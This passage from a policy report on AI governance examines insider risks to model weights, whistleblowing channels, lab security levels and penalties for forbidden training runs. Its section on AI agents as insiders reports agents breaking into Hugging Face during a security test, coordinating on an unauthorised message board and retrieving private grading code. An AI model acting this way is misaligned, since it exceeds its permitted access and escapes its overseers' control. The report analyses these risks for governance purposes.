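Whether a small operation is dangerous depends on its purpose. Twenty agents couldn't replace a national research programme or run a large part of an economy, but they might be enough to help a few people design a pathogen or look for flaws in a hospital's software, if the model is good enough at those things.

The lack of staff is a weaker obstacle, since software for running large models is freely available and the stolen model could help with its own maintenance. The lack of a successor matters a great deal in a commercial race, where a model can fall behind within months, but much less under a ban, because the stolen model stays close to the best in the world.

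The danger of theft also depends on when the rules take effect. If a ban starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, there are no dangerous weights to copy, and leaked methods become the greater worry. Dangerous weights can still be stolen under a licensing system, which allows approved laboratories to create them, or under a late ban that leaves existing models in use.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

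A thief has to succeed only once, so the risk depends on everyone who has access. Let p be the chance that one person with access commits a serious breach in a given year. The chance that this person doesn't is 1 − p. If n people behave independently for t years, the chance that none of them commits a breach is (1 − p)<sup>nt</sup>, and the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>nt</sup>

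Nobody knows the true value of p. With an illustrative value of 1 in 10,000, a group of 1,000 people has a 9.5% chance of at least one breach in a year and a 39% chance in five years. For 100 people, the chances are 1% and 5%. The result is just as sensitive to p as it is to the number of people:

| Illustrative p, per person per year | 100 people, 1 year | 100 people, 5 years | 1,000 people, 1 year | 1,000 people, 5 years |
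|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |

The number of people with access has to include those at every laboratory that holds a dangerous model, because a theft from any one laboratory is enough. Five licensed companies with 200 trusted employees each have, in total, the same exposure as one company with 1,000. Inspectors with access to the weights count too.

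The assumption of independence is doubtful. Colleagues share the same managers, grievances and political beliefs, and a foreign intelligence service may approach several of them at once. Suppose that p is either zero for everyone or 2 in 10,000 for everyone, depending on shared conditions, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the five-year risk for 1,000 people falls from 39% to 32%. Shared causes therefore make the formula overstate the chance of at least one breach and understate the chance of several.

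More importantly, p depends on the attacker as well as the employee. A spy agency will try harder as the weights become more valuable, and it will look for the employee most likely to say yes. Someone with a p of 1 in 10,000 ordinarily may be much more likely to give in to a large bribe or a threat to a relative. The formula is best used to compare arrangements, such as giving access to 100 people or to 1,000. It also describes theft better than it describes hiding a large training run, which would usually take several people working together.

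### Insiders in weapons programmes

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked from 1944 to 1946 at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. British officials had cleared Fuchs several times, and he confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered old Soviet messages. He had passed secrets for much of the previous eight years.

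Historians have identified at least three spies at Los Alamos besides Fuchs, in a laboratory that employed a few thousand people during the war. Four spies in two or three years would put p well above 1 in 10,000. Wartime conditions were unusual, since the Soviet Union was an ally and some scientists sympathised with it. But the case also shows that a shared belief can lead several people in one workplace to spy, even if they don't know about each other.

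A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took the designs and a knowledge of which companies sold the parts to Pakistan. Like Fuchs, he took no bomb material, but his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Once he had taken the designs, the Dutch could do nothing to stop further copying.

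The FBI's case against Bruce Ivins involves stolen material rather than stolen knowledge. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had made and sent the letters alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

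If the FBI was right, one trusted employee of a defensive programme carried out the attack with material from work, and investigators took almost seven years to identify him. Ivins had even helped them analyse the letters. Such a theft would not have given anyone a large stock of weapons or a missile to deliver them. Still, of the three cases, this one is the most similar to a theft of model weights, because a thief can grow more bacteria from a small sample without visibly reducing the laboratory's stock.

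These famous failures are poor evidence about the many people who had similar access and never misused it. They are better evidence about what happens after a breach. In all three cases, the authorities acted too late to prevent the harm. Dutch officials suspected Khan as early as 1975, and he lost access to sensitive work that year, but he had already copied centrifuge designs.

### Insiders at AI companies

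Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was starting an AI company in China, and told potential investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

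A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. The State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

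The prosecutors' account mentions no model weights. Ding's documents would mainly have helped someone who already had thousands of chips and wanted to run them as one machine, so they would be of little use to a small hidden project. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

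The judge's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is not very comforting, because the copying still went on for about 11 months at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. A more capable thief might have needed only one day. Google eventually detected and reported the copying, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that the material is still gone.

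The best-known case of sabotage happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company fired an intern in August 2024 and later confirmed that it did so because the intern had maliciously interfered with the training of an AI model, according to Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project but not its commercial products or large models, Futurism reported. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) for allegedly tampering with code, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

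By ByteDance's account, the damage was reversible, because the company lost computing time and its researchers' work but no secrets. ByteDance had good reason to play down the damage in public, though. The case shows that a very junior employee can have enough access to disrupt a training project.

The most recent case is still an allegation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, after the company found a recording device hidden in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he was not authorized to enter the room. OpenAI said at the time that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with illegal wiretapping,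 which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

It was unclear at first whether the device had recorded anything, because OpenAI could not recover any files from its memory card. Prosecutors have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026) reports that at least one meeting included representatives of a foreign government and that many of the conversations may contain trade secrets. Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They describe regular contact with Saudi officials and a member of the royal family.

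In late November a court released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors then asked a judge to revoke. His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

If the allegations are true, the recordings could have exposed research plans and business negotiations, but nobody has publicly accused Alfozan of taking a model. Under a control regime, executives and officials would discuss inspections in rooms like that one, so similar recordings might also reveal which sites the inspectors planned to visit or which of their meters weren't working.

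None of these three cases is known to have involved the weights of a leading model. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a company may never notice.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with access to a laboratory's systems can do much of what a rogue employee can. In June 2026 Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argued that governments should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as potential insiders, because the models have authorised access and can act against their organisation's wishes. They noted that most official definitions of an insider cover only people. Much of their evidence came from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, which they accepted might not predict what models do in real use. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR's investigation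 found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list attacks by AI systems on the infrastructure that hosts them among the most cost-effective subjects for security research. The formula for human insiders is a poor guide to this risk, because copies of one model have the same weights and tend to have the same faults. If one copy is willing to break the rules, hundreds of others may be willing too, and they can work together much faster than human conspirators.

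## Guarding against insiders while relying on them to report violations

Laboratories protect their models mainly by giving fewer people access to them and telling each person less. But a control regime needs people inside who can notice a forbidden training run and report it. Some protections make that much harder, while others hardly affect it.

### Limiting what an insider can do

| Protection | Harm it mainly addresses | How an insider could still succeed |
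|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Copying weights, misusing a model | Be one of the few |
| Two-person approval | Copying weights, altering a model, falsifying records | Recruit or deceive the second person |
| Vetting | Spying planned before the person was hired | Change sides after the check |
| Separation of knowledge | Leaking research methods | Learn the rest from colleagues |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying weights | Take something small, such as a method |
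| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | Copying weights, even by system administrators | Exploit a flaw in the hardware, or misuse the model without copying it |

Two-person approval requires a colleague's agreement before anyone can copy weights, change a training run or sign the records of computing use. With 1,000 people and the earlier illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one serious breach in a year is 9.5%, but the chance that two or more people commit one is only about 0.5%. With 100 people, the chance of two or more is 0.005%. These figures are less reassuring against spies, because an agency that has recruited one employee can look for a second. Two-person approval can also fail in a more ordinary way, when a busy colleague approves every request without reading it.

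Limits on outgoing data work because weights are much larger than a model's answers. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about a month at the 3 megabits per second that a busy chatbot needs, even if the thief used the whole connection. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had limited outgoing data and required two people to authorise access to weights. A laboratory also has to block the ports on its machines and check what people carry out, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

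Research methods are harder to protect because someone can describe a valuable one in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways methods can leak. The experts consulted for it thought even the weakest attackers could readily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely. The paper's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge, so that someone who prepares training data, for example, doesn't learn how colleagues designed the network.

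Vetting is supposed to keep out people who are likely to spy. Gekker and colleagues note that ordinary company checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. Government investigators also look at a person's debts, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and sometimes use a lie detector. Because spies are rare, any such check will flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. In 2003 a National Research Council panel gave the example of lie-detector tests on 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. A check can also go out of date, so Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating it periodically and whenever someone gets access to more sensitive material.

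Encryption protects weights on a disk, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine can copy them then. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip that administrators can't read. Gekker and colleagues warn that today's versions depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. Most work so far covers running models rather than training them. Gekker and colleagues propose a sealed device that would store the weights, do all the calculations itself and release only the model's answers, but it is probably several years from production.

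### RAND's five levels and the state of laboratory security

The usual scale for this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level of the scale is defined by the attackers it should stop. The times in the table are estimates that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026.

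| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time for a laboratory to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a limited effort | No estimate |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About one year |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Two to three years |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least five years, with government help |

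Level 3 is the lowest level meant to stop insiders. An employee working for a major spy agency would have that agency's tools and advice, so stopping them would presumably take level 4 or 5. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for level 5, the highest, which is meant to withstand attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

Gekker and colleagues don't rate individual laboratories, and they say auditors lack practical ways to check whether a company meets such a standard. Their estimate of one year suggests that a typical laboratory had not reached level 3 by mid-2026. Some of the authors disclose a commercial interest, because Irregular sells security assessments to AI laboratories and could gain business if companies followed the agenda. But other evidence also suggests that protection against insiders was weak. When Anthropic raised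 its security standard in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. In *Security*, an undated talk about protecting model weights, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept them on researchers' laptops.

The most detailed public account concerns OpenAI. Staff began warning its leaders about weak security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The company kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents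 about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies should limit employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

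The companies have also hired people with experience of espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta lets only approved people into the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to try. These measures show that the companies take spies seriously, but outsiders can't tell how well the measures work.

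### What the protections cost

Researchers work more slowly when they have to ask permission to see code or run an experiment. If only two people understand a system, work stops when they are away. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect laboratories at levels 4 and 5 to need isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communications.

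Government-style vetting could exclude many of the best researchers. American security clearances generally require citizenship, and a study by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. Some of those excluded would go to laboratories in other countries and take their knowledge with them. Gekker and colleagues suggest one alternative, a narrower investigation without a formal clearance.

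Repeated checks on employees' money, travel and online activity also amount to surveillance, and a company could use the results against a union organiser or a critic as easily as against a spy.

A control regime would reduce one of these drawbacks. Companies neglect security partly because strict measures would let less careful rivals get ahead, and this reason disappears if every licensed laboratory has to meet the same standard. Supporters of a long halt would even welcome slower research. But the surveillance and travel limits would remain, and both discourage employees from reporting violations.

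### Insiders who exposed secret weapons programmes

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1975. Western governments had suspected this, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Pasechnik told British intelligence that the programme was about ten times larger than they had thought.

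Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership privately in 1990, and their experts visited several of the sites in January 1991. By then the Soviets had had more than a year to prepare, and they denied everything. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year. Satellites had photographed many of the buildings, but it took people who had worked inside to explain what they were for.

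Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. He secretly took about 60 photographs there and gave them to *The Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. Experts who examined his evidence concluded that Israel might have built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. American inspectors had visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that extracted plutonium. Israel had reportedly hidden the lifts down to it behind false walls.

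Before the newspaper published the story, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel kept its weapons. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu had not revealed a violation of it, and no international inspectorate had the authority to act on his evidence.

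Both men revealed things that inspectors and satellites had missed, but only after the programmes had existed for well over a decade. That was early enough to matter in the Soviet case, because the programme was still developing new weapons. A report about a training run has to arrive much sooner, because the run may last only a month.

### How often people reveal secrets

The weakest-link formula for theft also applies to secrets if p is the yearly chance that one person who knows of a violation reveals it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p to show that scientists could not have kept secret a faked moon landing or an invented climate crisis.

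Grimes estimated leak rates from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed that each secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The surveillance programme, with 30,000 people and six years, gave a leak rate of 4.09 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per person per year, or about 1 in 240,000. The Tuskegee study gave almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 2.45 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. Grimes used the lowest rate for the main results, to favour the supposed conspirators.

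All three cases are secrets that came out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls the study seriously flawed and argues that it is difficult to know how many conspiracies succeed. If many similar secrets are still hidden, the true rate is lower than these cases suggest. Grimes accepted that this might bias the estimate upwards, but thought generous headcounts more than offset it. The 30,000 people were the agency's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 of them knew, the rate would be 30 times higher.

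The mathematics also has faults. Grimes's formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. When the number of conspirators falls over time, the formula lowers the probability that the secret has already leaked, which is impossible. Readers quoted in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called some of the equations flawed and the input values "completely unsupportable". *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used a formula that avoids the falling probability but kept the old leak rate. For groups of a few thousand people or fewer, the simpler weakest-link formula gives nearly the same answers as Grimes's, so the main uncertainty is in the value of p.

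The two weapons programmes suggest how much p can vary. If Biopreparat had about 30,000 workers throughout the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it had one major defection in 450,000 person-years, about half of Grimes's lowest rate. At Dimona, reportedly only about 150 people could enter the underground plant, so one disclosure in about 20 years is one in 3,000 person-years, or 150 times the Biopreparat rate. These figures are very rough, and they come from programmes that are famous because someone disclosed them.

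The philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", discussed in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, helps to explain the difference. People are more likely to reveal a secret when they would suffer little for it and gain a lot. Governments can therefore raise p by protecting and rewarding people who report violations, or lower it by punishing them and their families.

### Smaller projects have fewer witnesses

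A violator that needs fewer chips also needs fewer people to buy, install and run them. The table uses illustrative team sizes and assumes a two-year project, including preparation. The last column applies the earlier theft rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year and assumes that everyone on the project can access the weights.

| Training run | Chips for 100 days | People who know | Chance of a report, lowest Grimes rate | Chance of a report, highest Grimes rate | Chance of a theft |
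|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 289,000 | 5,000 | 4% | 91% | 63% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 28,900 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 39% | 18% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,890 | 100 | 0.08% | 5% | 2% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 289 | 20 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.4% |

A project with thousands of staff is hard to keep secret and hard to protect from thieves, but both problems nearly disappear with 20 people. Reports probably decline more steeply than the table suggests. Someone choosing only 20 people can pick relatives, old colleagues or committed believers, so p falls along with the number of people. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system, whistleblowers therefore become less useful at about the same point as satellites do.

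A report is also most likely to come before training starts. At the highest Grimes rate, there is a 39% chance that one of 1,000 people reports the project during the two years, but only a 2% chance during a one-month training run. Inspectors need to hear from the people who order the equipment and prepare the building, many of whom may not know the project's purpose.

AI agents could reduce the number of witnesses further by doing much of the research and maintenance. An agent might conceivably report a violation itself. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to alert the authorities to apparent fraud. But someone running a secret project could train its agents not to do this, or give them no way to contact outsiders.

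Smaller teams also make interviews less productive. Suppose inspectors interview 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees, chosen at random, and each interviewee who knows of a hidden run has a 10% chance of revealing it. The inspectors have about a 40% chance of learning of the run if 50 employees know of it, but only about 5% if five do.

### Keeping secrets without hiding violations

Dividing knowledge among staff protects research methods, but it also makes violations harder to recognise. Many Biopreparat employees had a cover story about civilian or defensive work and saw only their own part. In an AI laboratory that divided knowledge this way, one engineer might know that a cluster was busy and another that someone had ordered unusual training data, without either knowing enough to be suspicious.

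A laboratory can avoid some of this conflict, because employees can notice a forbidden training run without being able to copy the resulting model. Hundreds of them could see a schedule showing which chips each project was using, while only a few could access the weights. Two-person approval also creates a witness, because at least two people must know about each important action. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted prevents copying without hiding that a run took place.

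The conflict between guarding against insiders and relying on them to report violations is harder to avoid when the secrets are research methods. An employee has to understand a project to judge whether its research is forbidden, and that understanding may be enough to leak it. Even a shared schedule would give a spy useful information about the size and timing of a company's projects. This risk is easier to accept under a regime meant mainly to prevent the theft of weights than under one that also restricts research.

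### Legal protection for people who report

Reporting a problem inside the company is often not enough. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, two employees warned senior executives by email that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. An authority with the power to demand changes might have responded differently.

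Employees have also had reason to fear speaking to outsiders. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

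A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who reports. But the protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician or outside contractor who noticed a secret cluster would have to rely on more general laws.

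The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people. Since August 2026 it has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. An engineer in San Francisco can also send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but would probably struggle to enforce European rights against an American employer.

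A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 proposed federal protection for people who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law, or serious dangers to the public that a company has failed to address. It also proposed barring companies from using employment contracts to take that protection away.

A ban on certain training runs would simplify the law in one respect, because anyone who reported such a run would be reporting an illegal act. But if governments took over frontier laboratories or classified their work, an employee who told foreign inspectors about a violation could go to prison for revealing state secrets. American law gives intelligence employees protected ways to complain to inspectors general and Congress, but not to an international body. Each country in an agreement would therefore have to make an explicit exception for reports to inspectors.

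### Reporting directly to inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes confidential reporting channels that cover only possible violations of the agreement. An employee could use them without publishing anything or handing over a model.

A useful report could be very short. In the earlier example, a company invented ten of the 1,000 stretches in its training records, and inspectors who chose at random had to rerun 206 of them for a 90% chance of finding an invented one. If an employee told them which day to look at, and all ten were among that day's 72 stretches, they would need to rerun only about 15 for the same chance. The employee wouldn't have to reveal any code, and inspectors could check the claim through the rerun instead of taking the employee's word. Checking reports this way would also limit the harm from false ones made by rivals or angry former staff.

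The hardest part is concealing who made the report. If an employee visits the inspectors' office and inspectors arrive at the company the next day, the company can guess who reported it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by interviewing many randomly chosen employees in private on every visit, so that talking to them is normal. They could also wait for the next routine visit before acting on a report, or check several other records along with the suspicious one. Waiting protects the source but gives the violator more time to finish the training run.

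Security monitoring also makes it hard to stay anonymous. A system designed to catch spies by flagging unusual file access or contact with outsiders would also flag someone gathering evidence for inspectors. A regime could require laboratories to provide phones and rooms that their security staff don't monitor, but a spy could use those too. Limiting each message to a few hundred words would leave enough room to describe a violation and make it impossible to send model weights, but a spy could still send a short description of a method.

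Money could make people more willing to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and some awards have exceeded $100 million. An AI inspectorate could offer similar sums and a new home abroad for the employee's family. Large rewards would attract more false reports, but inspectors can check these easily at a declared site where they can rerun the work. Checking a claim about a hidden site is much harder because inspectors have to gain access to a building that its owner says has nothing to do with AI.

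### Whether this could work in an authoritarian state

Pasechnik's defection shows that even the Soviet Union could not keep every insider quiet. But it also depended on luck, because he escaped during a business trip abroad. The travel limits that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for the highest security levels would have kept him in Leningrad. China may already be using similar limits, since DeepSeek reportedly took some of its researchers' passports in 2025. A government could defend such a rule as protection against spies, and inspectors would struggle to prove that it had another purpose.

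Insiders who report violations can risk their lives. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes and was married to Saddam Hussein's daughter, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials feared what he would reveal, so they gave UN inspectors a huge collection of documents, including new details of the country's biological weapons. Kamel returned six months later after promises of a pardon and was killed within days. Few engineers would take that risk to report a training run, particularly if their families couldn't leave with them.

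An anonymous channel helps only if people trust it. The state may control the phone network and have informants in the inspectorate, since it can usually nominate staff there. It could also send false reports through the channel to learn how inspectors respond. Baker and his colleagues consider ways to protect whistleblowers from a hostile state, but nobody has tested such a channel against a government determined to find its users.

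A large Chinese violation would still be harder to keep secret than a small one. China's leading AI laboratories are mostly commercial companies whose staff change jobs, publish papers and have friends abroad, unlike the employees of a closed weapons institute. If such a company took part in a secret training run involving thousands of people, some information might well leak. But foreign governments would have to rely on their own spies to find a team of 20 in a military laboratory.

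This would also make an agreement uneven. American employees could talk to inspectors, journalists or members of Congress with some legal protection, so an American violation would be more likely to be exposed than a Chinese one of the same size. American negotiators would have reason to demand more physical inspections in China to compensate, while China could point out that the United States also prosecutes people who reveal military secrets.

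## What follows when a violation is found

Once a forbidden training run is detected, someone still has to shut it down or punish its owner. A violator who expects neither has little reason to fear discovery.

### When penalties deter and when responses come in time

A penalty deters a violator who weighs costs against benefits if:

gain from cheating < chance of getting caught × penalty

If a violator has a 10% chance of being punished, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter the violation. The chance of punishment can be much lower than the chance of detection. If inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting a training run, then a 50% chance of convincing other governments, and those governments have a 50% chance of acting, the violator has only a 20% chance of being punished.

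This condition assumes that the violator is penalized but keeps the forbidden model. If enforcers stop the run before it finishes, the violator also loses the gain, so a smaller penalty is enough.

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the model | Penalty needed if enforcers stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times the gain | 9 times the gain |
| 50% | 2 times | Equal to the gain |
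| 90% | 1.1 times | 0.11 times |

To stop a run, enforcers also have to be quick enough:

time to detect + time to respond < time to complete the violation

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. Suppose inspectors visit each suspicious site once a year, would recognise the cluster at once, and need ten days to get its power cut off. They can stop the run in time only if they visit during its first 19 days, a chance of about 5%. With a visit every 30 days the chance is 63%, and to be certain they would have to visit at least every 19 days. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds, the run would take less than ten days, and even immediate detection would be too late.

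A regime can gain time by also forbidding preparations for training. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is itself a violation, so enforcers can act before training starts. If the owner needs six months to install the chips, and inspectors would recognise the half-built cluster, a yearly visit has a 55% chance of coming in time.

Nuclear experts similarly calculate breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium that lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could also visit its main enrichment plant daily. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one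 or two weeks.

Even after breakout, Iran would have needed months to turn the material into a weapon, whereas a finished AI model is ready to use. But negotiators could lengthen the breakout time for AI in much the same way, by limiting the size of clusters. On 1,000 chips, the same training run would take 289 days.

### Fines, lost licences and chip cut-offs

A fine works best against a company that wants to stay in business under the government imposing it. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion risks the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine deters only violations worth less than $750 million to it. A company that expected a forbidden model to put it years ahead of its rivals might treat the fine as a business expense. Losing its licence would cost it far more, but officials would hesitate to close a company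 whose models hospitals and banks relied on.

Aguirre would make some penalties personal. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes the heaviest liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges, whose penalties they couldn't pass on to shareholders as they can a fine. Judges could also order a company to halt dangerous training before it harmed anyone. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale harm to the public, and would use it mainly until a regulator was ready.

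Governments could also stop selling chips to a violator. This would be a serious long-term penalty for a company or state that depends on imports, but someone who already has 10,000 working chips can finish the run without buying more. Aguirre also proposes chips that need regular permission to keep working. If each permission covered only a few hours, enforcers could stop a run the same day, but a hidden cluster would probably use chips without that feature.

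### Sanctions and the North Korean case

When the violator is a state, the mildest of the serious penalties is usually economic. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to examine two waste sites, and North Korea responded in March 1993 by announcing that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

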